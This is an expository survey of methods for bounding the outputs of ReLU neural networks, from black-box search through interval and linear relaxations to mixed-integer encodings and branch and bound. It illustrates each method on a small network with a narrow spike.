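# Architecture-based and black-box methods for analysing the outputs of neural networks

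## What output analysis asks, and how much a method may know

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, and passes them through a sequence of layers to produce one or more output numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear step called an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

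Output analysis tries to determine which outputs a trained network can produce over a set of inputs. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a network that controls a car can ever command a throttle setting beyond the rated limit (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*). The usual check is to run the network on a large sample of inputs, but *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the input space is effectively infinite, so the answer has to cover inputs that no one has tried. Architecture-based methods look for it by using the weights to reason through the layers. Black-box methods can only run the network, so they search for the inputs that give the highest or lowest output.

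### The output range problem

Take a network F with a single output and a set P of allowed inputs. The output range is the interval from the smallest to the largest value of F over P. Dutta and colleagues ask for an interval [ℓ, u] that meets two conditions. It must contain F(x) for every x in P, and it must be tight to within a chosen tolerance δ:

max F ≥ u − δ and min F ≤ ℓ + δ, both taken over P.

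The first condition is of little use without the second, since the interval from minus a billion to a billion would usually satisfy it. In a less extreme example from *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a proof that a self-driving car's most extreme steering angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees is probably too imprecise to guarantee anything about the car.

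In most work on this problem, P is a box, meaning that each input varies between its own lower and upper limits. The input dimension is the number of inputs free to vary. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so over a closed box each output reaches a minimum, a maximum and every value between them. The minimum and maximum therefore fully determine the set of values that a single output can take.

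Much of the literature addresses yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the output ever exceeds 10. Knowing the output range answers every question of that kind at once. Conversely, one can approximate the maximum by testing one threshold after another, halving the remaining interval each time. Strong and colleagues found this wasteful because successive tests repeat much of the work.

### From robustness to the sign of one number

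A classifier outputs one score for each class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. It is robust around a given input if no small change to that input changes the class. Checking robustness reduces to finding a range.

Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph the scores 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and 2.3 for fox. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, here 0.5. Now let every pixel change by up to some small amount ε, which gives a box of inputs around the photograph. In the notation of Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, the margin at an input x is

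h(x) = min over all i ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_i(x)],

where y is the correct class and f_i is the score of class i. If the minimum of h over the box is positive, every photograph in the box comes out as a cat. If it is negative, the input that gives the minimum is a counterexample, an allowed input for which the property fails. (A minimum of exactly zero is a tie, and authors differ on whether to count it as a pass.)

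The subtraction can be built into the network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) adds layers at the end that compute the differences between scores and output the smallest, so the method only has to consider the minimum of a single output. If that minimum is positive, the property holds by that amount.

Treating the margin as one output matters because separate ranges for the scores don't capture how the scores vary together. Dutta and colleagues suggest finding a range for each score and then checking whether the ranges allow another class to win. They present this as an exact test, but it is conclusive only when it rules out every other class. Say the cat score ranges from 3 to 6 and the dog score from 2 to 5. The ranges overlap, so the test allows dog to win. Yet if the cat score is always exactly one higher than the dog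 score, dog can never win, and the range of the margin shows this.

### A network with a narrow spike

A very small network is enough to separate the methods from one another. It has one input x, which varies from −1 to 1, and it computes

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 2000[ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

The first two terms add up to the absolute value of x, because exactly one of them is active on each side of zero. The bracket is zero until x = 0.5, where its first unit switches on and the bracket starts to rise with slope 1, reaching 0.001 at x = 0.501. The second unit then switches on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so the bracket falls back to zero at x = 0.502, where the third unit cancels the remaining slope. Multiplying by 2000 turns this bump into a spike of height 2.

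| x runs from | Slope of g | g goes from |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −1 | 1 to 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.501 | 2001 | 0.5 to 2.501 |
| 0.501 to 0.502 | −1999 | 2.501 to 0.502 |
| 0.502 to 1 | 1 | 0.502 to 1 |

The graph of g is a V with its point at zero and both arms reaching a height of 1, plus a narrow spike halfway up the right arm. The base of the spike is one thousandth of the graph's width. The true output range is 0 to 2.501, with the minimum at x = 0 and the maximum at the tip of the spike, x = 0.501. Without the spike, the range would be 0 to 1. As a network, g has a single hidden layer of five ReLU units, whose output weights are 1, 1, 2000, −4000 and 2000.

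The example is artificial, but training can produce something similar in more typical networks. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks and planted 206 counterexamples in them that standard searches miss. One part of their training objective rewarded a wrong answer at each chosen point, while the other rewarded robust answers everywhere else. The two parts conflicted enough to make training difficult. Because the researchers had to aim for this result, their work shows that such networks exist but doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces a hidden spike.

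### Outer bounds and inner estimates

Suppose we run g at 201 evenly spaced inputs, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The grid contains 0.50 and 0.51 but nothing between them, so the smallest output found is 0 and the largest is 1. The interval from 0 to 1 is an inner estimate. It always lies inside the true range, because every query (a run of the network on a chosen input) yields a value that g actually takes. More queries can widen the estimate, but never beyond the true range.

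An outer bound is an interval proved to contain the whole range. For g, 0 to 6 would be a correct but loose outer bound. Combining the two kinds of answer narrows down where the maximum can be. If a proof shows that the maximum of g is at most 2.6 and a query has returned 2.501, the true maximum lies between 2.501 and 2.6.

Queries alone cannot supply the outer half, however they are chosen. The function g equals the absolute value of x at every input outside the spike. If a method uses only outputs and all its queries fall outside the spike, it receives the same data from both functions and must give the same answer for both, although the maximum of |x| is 1 and the maximum of g is 2.501. Adding queries does not help, because any finite list of inputs leaves gaps where a narrower spike would fit. To rule out such a spike, a method needs some further fact about the function.

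A single query at x = 0.501 shows that g exceeds 2, but no number of queries can prove that g never exceeds 3. Bunel and colleagues stress that verification must prove that no counterexample can exist, not just report that a search failed to find one. The annual competition for verification tools relies on the same asymmetry when tools disagree. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, since it can supply an input and the organisers can run the network on it.

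Search methods sometimes treat an inner estimate of the output range as if it contained the whole range. *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) defines its task as finding an interval that contains the range, but its method is simulated annealing, a random search that uses only output values. The search is guaranteed to converge only in the long run, so stopping it at any finite point gives an inner estimate. SobolBox, a black-box entrant in the 2026 competition, likewise reports that a property holds when the output bounds it has found by searching contain no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" in the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

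The missing guarantee is called soundness. A method is sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does; for ranges, this means that the method always gives an outer bound. A sound method may still fail to reach a verdict. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). They ask whether y always stays above −5, which it does, since its lowest value is −4. But a sound method that bounds the two ReLU units separately would allow both to reach 4 at once, so it could conclude only that y is at least −8 and would have to answer "unknown".

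A complete method, given enough time, settles every question in its class as true or false. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead call a method complete if it returns "true" for every true property. They note that, oddly, this definition makes a search complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. Such a search is also unsound and could easily be wrong on g. Bunel and colleagues distinguish complete methods from unsound ones, which is the more useful sense because it makes both answers trustworthy.

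A sound proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, a limit that queries do not share. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse the network in exact real arithmetic, while a query runs a program that rounds. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0; in double precision it gives 1. The order of additions also affects the result, and it can vary between machines. The discrepancies are usually small, but Szász and colleagues also built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on such rounding details, and the sound verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed programs. An outer bound proved for the exact function therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the running program.

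### What a method may know

At the lowest level of access, a black-box method can only choose inputs, run the network and read the outputs. It works on almost anything that runs, and Rojas and colleagues argue that assuming so little about the architecture widens the range of networks they can handle. They also say that outputs at individual points are all one can obtain from a deep network, which is true in some situations but not of deep networks in general.

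Dutta and colleagues compute the gradient in the same pass as the output. The gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each input, and so the direction in which the output climbs fastest. Most neural network software can compute it by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. A method that uses gradients but does not analyse the layers is a grey-box method. Gradients speed up a search a great deal when the slope leads towards the extreme. They don't help detect the spike in g from a distance, because outside the spike g has the same slope as the absolute value of x. A search that follows the gradient upwards from x = 0.6 stops at x = 1, where g is 1.

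A Lipschitz constant is a different kind of knowledge. It is a number K such that the output changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs. For g, the smallest valid K is 2001, the steepest slope in the table. With K, each query also limits the output at all nearby inputs, so a finite set of queries can prove an outer bound. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, calculate K from the activation functions and the weights. Their search then needs only K and the ability to run the network, but someone must first have inspected the network to calculate K, or must guarantee that K is valid.

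A method with the fullest access can use all the weights and the type of every layer. An architecture-based method, also called white-box, has a separate rule for each layer type and uses these rules to propagate bounds from the inputs to the output. With this access, the spike in g is no longer hidden, because the biases give the thresholds 0.5, 0.501 and 0.502, and the output weights are in the thousands.

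The same is possible on a larger scale. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test on constructed ReLU networks with 12 inputs and at least six hidden layers of 64 units. Each network's largest output lies on a narrow spike that random sampling does not find. The AI model Astra was given all the weights and could run the network up to 50 times, but had no hint that a spike existed. It found the maximum in all 20 networks. It merged units that were copies or mirror images of one another, removed those that could never switch on, then solved the small optimisation problem that remained and proved the answer using exact fractions. It typically ran the network once, to confirm the result. A trained network may not simplify this much, so the test is better evidence of what weights can reveal than of how much work it usually takes to read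 them.

A tool that relies on rules for layers can handle only the layers it has rules for. Bright, another 2026 competition entrant that Ladner and colleagues describe, so far supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. SobolBox makes no assumptions about the architecture, but its way of choosing sample points limits it to 21,201 input dimensions.

Researchers do not agree on what to call these levels. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) studies networks whose structure is unknown but which still allow backpropagation, as can happen when a company supplies a network as a compiled file to make it run faster. The paper notes that researchers in derivative-free optimisation, which searches without using gradients, would call such a network a black box, while others would call it a grey box. It uses the term "nonwhite-box" instead.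 As an example of the grey-box usage, it cites *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2020), which sorts methods by whether they need a model's complete internals, its gradients, or only its predictions.

Work on evaluating large AI models draws the boundaries between white-, grey- and black-box access differently again. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts gradients as white-box access and uses "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals, such as the activations of hidden units. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and other deployment records, without access to the weights. A claim that a method "works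 on black boxes" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the method needs gradients, a Lipschitz constant, or only the outputs.

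## Bounding the output layer by layer

Architecture-based methods carry bounds through a network one layer at a time. Each type of layer has a rule that converts bounds on its inputs into bounds on its outputs. If every rule is sound, the final interval is an outer bound, however deep the network is. The interval's width depends largely on how much information the rules keep about how neurons vary together.

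### Interval propagation

The simplest rules keep a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The upper limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The lower limit is calculated from the opposite choices. ReLU never decreases, so its rule applies ReLU to both limits. The whole calculation takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

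For the spike network g, with x between −1 and 1, the five hidden neurons get these intervals:

| Neuron | Output weight | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 2000 | −1.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.501) | −4000 | −1.501 to 0.499 | 0 to 0.499 |
| ReLU(x − 0.502) | 2000 | −1.502 to 0.498 | 0 to 0.498 |

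The first two neurons add up to the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1, but adding their intervals gives a range of 0 to 2. For the whole network, the upper limit is 1 + 1 + 2000 × 0.5 + 2000 × 0.498 = 1998, and the lower limit is −4000 × 0.499 = −1996. The true range is 0 to 2.501, so the bound is sound but far too loose to be useful.

Every interval in the table is exact, but adding them up in the last layer introduces error. The output could reach 1998 only if ReLU(−x) were 1, which happens only at x = −1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) were 0.5, which happens only at x = 1. Interval propagation does not account for the neurons sharing an input, so it combines worst cases that cannot occur together.

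Trained networks have the same problem. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested two tools on 40 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The interval-based bounds in a MathWorks library proved none of the properties. A method that tracks how neurons depend on one another proved 19, in under a second each on average. (At least six of the 40 properties are false, so no sound tool could have proved them all.)

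### A triangle around each ReLU

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by straight-line functions of its input instead of by constants. Let z be the input to a ReLU, and suppose that earlier calculations have shown that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged. If u is at most 0, it returns 0. Both cases are exact. The neuron is unstable if l is negative and u is positive, and then three inequalities hold:

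ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU graph between z = l and z = u. The upper edge joins the two ends of the graph and is furthest above it at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the edge has height −ul/(u − l).

For the first two neurons of g, l is −1 and u is 1. The upper edges are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add them, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. Adding the lower bounds ReLU(x) ≥ x and ReLU(−x) ≥ −x also cancels x, so the sum is at least 0. The bound is now 0 to 1, which is exact. In the previous section's toy network from Bunel and colleagues, the same cancellation raises the lower bound from −8 to the true minimum of −4.

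### Substituting backwards

The triangles of all the neurons, together with the exact equations for the weighted sums, form a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard solvers can handle it, but they are slow when there are thousands of neurons and each one first needs its own l and u. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which needs no solver. It bounds each neuron's output with one line above and one below. For an unstable ReLU, the line above is the upper edge of the triangle, and the line below is az for some slope a between 0 and 1.

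To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN works from the last layer back to the first:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. The result is linear in the inputs to that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the neurons one layer back. Substitute those sums and collect the terms.
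4. Repeat until only the network's own inputs remain.
5. Set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

For a lower bound, the choices in steps 2 and 5 are reversed. The limits go in only at the end because shared inputs cancel when step 3 collects the terms. The lines depend on l and u, so the procedure must first run for every neuron in every earlier layer. With m layers of n neurons, the total time grows as m²n³. In 2018, a network of more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

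Any slope a from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On their larger test networks, they certified perturbations 19 to 26% larger with this choice than with an earlier method that keeps the two lines parallel.

The rule works badly on g. The neuron ReLU(x − 0.501) has a negative output weight, so an upper bound on g uses the neuron's lower line, and the rule gives that line a slope of 0. The upper bound is then 1 + 998(x + 1), which reaches 1997 at x = 1, only 1 less than the bound from interval propagation. With a slope of 0.2495, the terms in x would cancel and the upper bound would be about 1499. Current tools search for good slopes. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, tunes them by gradient ascent.

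### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to record shared inputs. It describes a set of values as a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that varies between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input contain the same coefficient, so their common part can cancel. The method computes the effect of weighted sums on a zonotope exactly. At an unstable ReLU, it encloses the function's graph between two parallel lines and adds a new coefficient for the position between them.

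For the first two neurons of g, this gives

ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4,

where e₁ and e₂ are the new coefficients. The sum is 1/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/4, which lies between 0 and 1, so the answer is again exact. Zonotopes remain in use. They are the basis of CORA and PyRAT, two of the entrants that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The star sets in NNV3 are more general: they allow any linear inequalities between the coefficients, so they can represent the triangle itself. These are what proved the 19 ACAS Xu properties.

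### The limit of one neuron at a time

Triangles, CROWN and zonotopes all find the exact range of the sum of the first two neurons of g, which interval propagation does not. But none of these methods gives a useful bound on the whole network:

| Method | Lower bound on g | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1996 | 1998 |
| CROWN with its standard slopes | −1996 | 1997 |
| Zonotope | −1498 | 1499 |
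| All triangles, as one linear program | −1496.5 | 1499 |
| True range | 0 | 2.501 |

The linear program uses the same x for every neuron, so the remaining error comes from the slack in each triangle. At x = 0.501, the true value of ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0.001, but its triangle allows values up to 0.375. The output weight of 2000 turns that into an error of about 750. ReLU(x − 0.502) adds about as much again, because for a given x, each neuron can take any value its triangle allows, regardless of the other's value.

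Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a large family of methods. They placed CROWN, zonotopes and several others in one framework and proved that none could give tighter bounds than the linear program over all the triangles. Methods that use the problem's dual, a standard way to obtain bounds in optimisation, have the same limit.

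To find out whether the limit matters in practice, they solved the linear programs exactly, using 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. One of the networks classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and no special training for robustness. Its robust error is the share of test images that it gets wrong under some allowed change. For pixel changes of up to 0.02, a search for counterexamples and an exact solver with a time limit placed this error between 10.2% and 13.5%. The triangles gave an upper bound of 26.4%, and a faster approximate method gave 35.1%. The gap was much smaller for a network trained to make such bounds tight. For changes of up to 0.1, its robust error was 14.5%, and the triangles gave an upper bound of 17.2%.

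Salman and colleagues called the limit a "convex relaxation barrier", but it applies only to methods that relate each neuron's output only to its own input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that still treats neurons one at a time. A fast algorithm based on it outperformed the best possible result from triangle relaxations.

Extra information about one neuron can tighten the bound. For example, the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) calculate in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. But since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. If we add that inequality, x₂ cancels and the bound is exactly 1. The triangle misses this bound because its constraints on the ReLU use only the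 difference x₁ − x₂, not x₂ itself.

### Bounding neurons jointly

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that link several neurons. For g, a sensible group is the three neurons that form the spike. Their weighted sum stays between 0 and 2, which a joint relaxation can capture. The other two neurons together contribute between 0 and 1, so the bound on g, which was thousands wide, shrinks to the interval [0, 3]. Treating all five neurons jointly gives the exact range.

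Finding good inequalities for a group takes work, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) therefore selects only two or three neurons from a single layer, choosing those whose loose bounds seem to affect the output most. The number of sign patterns the scheme considers still grows from 4 for a pair of neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. In a small example network, single-neuron bounds placed the output between −0.15 and 40.1. Joint bounds on one pair narrowed this to between 0.1 and 26.1, which proved that the output is never negative.

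They added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness questions about digit classifiers, with a limit of just under four hours per question. Marabou settled 202 with its usual single-neuron bounds and 301 with the selected joint bounds. It settled only 94 when the researchers computed joint bounds for groups throughout the network, because computing them took too long. On easy questions, the extra work often wasted time. The totals also include the search that Marabou runs after the initial bounding, so they measure how much the bounds help a verifier rather than how tight the bounds are.

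A convex relaxation applied layer by layer cannot be exact for every network, however many neurons it considers jointly. Mao and colleagues prove this in a paper with computer-checked proofs. Their simplest example is a network whose first hidden layer outputs a pair (u₁, u₂). Over the allowed inputs, the pair can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. A convex region that contains two points must contain the whole line between them, so every convex relaxation of this layer includes (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 for every pair that occurs, so the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 or less when the true minimum is 1. Increasing the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

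Relaxing several layers together would solve the problem for this network. But if a relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, Mao and colleagues can make it inexact by inserting enough layers that pass their values on unchanged. The result rules out a single relaxation that is exact for all networks, but it does not establish how loose the bounds are on typical trained networks. Splitting the problem into cases, which the next section covers, avoids this limitation.

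### Which networks the rules cover

Many individual architecture-based tools have rules that fit only a narrow class of networks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight verifiers, chosen mainly for their results in the 2021 and 2022 competitions or their support in a common software framework. All eight accepted ReLU networks, but only four accepted the sigmoid activation and three accepted tanh, both of which are smooth S-shaped curves. Of the 16 tools that Tumlin and colleagues list, including their own, 14 handle fully connected networks, but only three handle recurrent ones, which process a sequence step by step.

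The approach also works for activation functions other than ReLU. Zhang and colleagues bound tanh and sigmoid with straight lines chosen according to how the curve bends. For positive inputs the curve bends downwards, so any tangent lies above it and a segment joining two of its points lies below it. For negative inputs the curve bends upwards, and these positions are reversed. If the input can have either sign, the method draws a line from one end of the curve that touches it on the other side of zero, and finds the point of contact by bisection. Backward substitution then works as it does for ReLU.

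Until 2020, researchers usually worked out these calculations by hand for each new architecture. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the process in a software library called auto_LiRPA. It treats a network as a computation graph, where each node is an operation and arrows lead to the operations that use its result. Each type of operation has a rule that converts a linear bound in terms of its result into one in terms of its inputs. The library applies these rules backwards from the output, much as backpropagation computes gradients.

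When several operations use the same value, the library processes all of them and adds up their coefficients before moving further back through the graph. This happens in a residual connection, where a value both enters a block of layers and skips past it to join the result. Xu and colleagues proved that the final bounds are sound for any graph without loops, provided that each operation's rule is sound. This includes recurrent networks once their steps are laid out one after another. A new architecture therefore needs a new rule only if it contains a new operation.

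Bounding rules now exist for many operations, so the criticism that the method is narrow applies more to particular tools than to the method itself. According to Ladner and colleagues, auto_LiRPA supports convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Its nonlinear functions include sigmoid, tanh and the trigonometric functions. Kaulen and colleagues list softmax among the functions that PyRAT handles, along with floor, which rounds down to a whole number and is not continuous. NNV3 covers video classifiers and networks that operate on graphs, such as models of a power grid, but it cannot yet handle attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in the input.

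### Where the rules still fail

A single operation without a rule stops the analysis, though sometimes a crude rule is available. For instance, the sine of any number lies between −1 and 1, so a tool could use that interval for every input. The resulting bound would still be sound, but it might be too loose to use because it would not account for how the sine changes with the input.

Even the best possible rule for products has a similar weakness. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the smallest convex region around the graph of ab allows every value from −1 to 1 when a and b are both 0, although the true product is 0. The region shrinks only if the ranges of a and b are narrower.

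Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, is hard to bound for a different reason. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the same quantity appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If two scores each vary between −1 and 1, applying interval rules to each step bounds the first share between 0.07 and 3.69, although the true range is 0.12 to 0.88. A rule for softmax as a whole can give tighter bounds, but tightening them further is still hard. On a network that combined ReLU, products and softmax, Shmuel and Katz found that Marabou settled 10 of 36 questions with single-neuron bounds, 29 with selected joint bounds, and all 36 with joint bounds throughout. Using joint bounds throughout took an average of 1.8 hours per question.

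Xu and colleagues measured the combined effect on small language models that judge whether a film review is positive, by counting the reviews for which the library could prove that the answer stays correct when up to six words are replaced by synonyms. An ordinarily trained transformer was right on 82.0% of unaltered reviews. The library could prove robustness for 38.7% of reviews with the best linear bounds and 0.6% with intervals. For an LSTM, a recurrent network that also relies on products, it could prove none with the linear bounds. Some of the unproved reviews may have real counterexamples, so loose bounds may not account for the whole drop. Training a transformer to keep the bounds tight raised the proved share to 77.4% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews to 78.5%. Support for an architecture is therefore weak evidence that a tool will give a useful answer about a network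 that someone else has already trained.

Verifiers need a description of a network's layers and their weights, which the annual competition supplies for every network in a standard format called ONNX. A compiled file may contain only machine instructions, with no layers to which a rule could apply, so better rules would not help. If the original network is available, someone can convert it to ONNX, but according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), this work is still largely manual and unverified. If the conversion contains an error, a proof about the ONNX version may not hold for the program in use, even without rounding differences.

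## Exact encodings and branch and bound

The triangle around an unstable ReLU is loose because it lets the neuron be partly on and partly off, whereas in a real run of the network each ReLU is either on or off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and a linear program can find its exact minimum and maximum. Exact methods therefore work through combinations of states. Because n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, much of the research is about ruling out most of them without examining each one.

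### An on/off variable for each neuron

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, we introduce a variable y for its output and a variable t that can only be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut, and y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

If t is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z, this makes y equal to z, and z cannot be negative because y is not. If t is 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, and z cannot be positive. Both cases match the ReLU exactly. If t could take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities would give y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper edge of the triangle. The exact problem therefore differs from the relaxation only in requiring t to be a whole number.

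The weighted sums between layers are already linear, so they go into the program unchanged. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the solver then maximises each output once and minimises it once. The spike network g needs five on/off variables. Only five of their 32 combinations cover an interval of inputs, and the solver returns the exact range, 0 to 2.501.

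This is called a big-M encoding because any large enough constant M could replace u and −l. An M larger than necessary keeps the encoding correct but loosens the relaxations the solver relies on. Strong and colleagues describe how MIPVerify, a verifier based on this encoding, first uses the solver to tighten each neuron's limits.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, handles the same cases through a logical search for a counterexample. It starts with no neuron fixed and replaces each unstable ReLU by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the known limits on y. A linear solver then looks for a point that satisfies these constraints and breaks the property. If there is none, the property holds. If it finds one, Reluplex checks whether every y equals ReLU(z). If so, the point is a counterexample. If not, Reluplex either repairs the values and continues solving, or splits the problem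 in two, with one neuron on in one branch and off in the other.

Suppose we want to know whether g can reach 3. The solver might return x = 0 with ReLU(x − 0.5) set to 0.5, although its true value there is 0. Reluplex could then split on that neuron. In the off branch, x is at most 0.5, so the whole spike is off and the two remaining neurons can contribute at most 0.5 and 1, which keeps g below 3. In the on branch, a further split on ReLU(x − 0.502) leaves two cases with maxima of 2.501 and 1. No branch can reach 3, which proves that g never does.

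### Bound, split, discard

Branch and bound uses the same kind of tree to find the extreme value itself. To find a maximum, it keeps a list of open cases and the highest output found so far:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output in each open case, usually from a relaxation.
2. Run the network on a promising input from the case, and update the highest output if the result beats it.
3. Discard the case if its upper bound is no higher than the highest output found.
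4. Otherwise split the case in two, by fixing a neuron on or off or by cutting an input interval, and return to step 1 for both halves.

Each split makes the relaxation tighter, since the limits l and u move closer together and some neurons become stable. With all the triangles as one linear program, the cases for g are:

| x runs from | Lower bound on g | Upper bound on g | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
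| −1 to 1 | −1496.5 | 1499 | split at 0.5 |
| −1 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | none needed |
| 0.5 to 1 | −3.482 | 4.493 | split at 0.501 |
| 0.5 to 0.501 | 0.5 | 2.501 | none needed |
| 0.501 to 1 | 0.502 | 2.501 | none needed |

Running g at x = 0.501 gives 2.501, and no remaining case has a higher upper bound, so 2.501 is the maximum. Running g at x = 0 gives 0, which matches the smallest lower bound, so 0 is the minimum. Splitting at 0, 0.5, 0.501 and 0.502 would leave five linear pieces whose endpoints give the same exact range, but bounding makes two of those splits unnecessary.

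Because g has one input and one hidden layer, fixing a neuron is equivalent to cutting the input interval, but the two differ in larger networks. Cutting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the input dimension. For image classifiers, tools usually split neurons instead. Kaulen and colleagues describe PyRAT as splitting inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

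Some tools that use star sets cut the set in two wherever a neuron could be either on or off, and carry both parts forward through the network exactly. Strong and colleagues point out that finding the maximum then takes one linear program for each final part, although the number of parts can grow exponentially.

### From verifiers to optimisers

Sherlock, Dutta and colleagues' tool for computing output ranges, alternates between local search and a mixed-integer solver. The search starts from an input and follows the gradient upwards. Each step solves a linear program over the inputs that switch on the same neurons as the current input, where the network is linear. When the search stops at some output v, Sherlock uses the mixed-integer solver to check whether any allowed input gives at least v + δ, where δ is the chosen tolerance. If one exists, the search restarts from there. If none exists,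 v + δ is a proved upper bound and lies within δ of the true maximum.

On g with δ = 0.1, a climb from x = −0.5 would end at x = −1, where g is 1. The solver would then find an input on the spike where g is at least 1.1, such as x = 0.5004. The next climb would reach the tip, and the solver would prove that no input brings g to 2.601. Each successful call to the solver raises the maximum found by at least δ, so the procedure must end. Local search takes little computation, while the solver finds a higher point when the climb gets stuck and proves the final bound. Dutta and colleagues applied Sherlock to networks of up to 1,500 neurons.

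Strong and colleagues showed how to turn several kinds of verifier into optimisers. Their extension of Marabou, which implements the Reluplex algorithm, uses the linear program in each branch to maximise the output rather than to find any counterexample. It closes a branch if the branch's upper bound is below the best output found, or if the point that attains the bound also satisfies every ReLU exactly.

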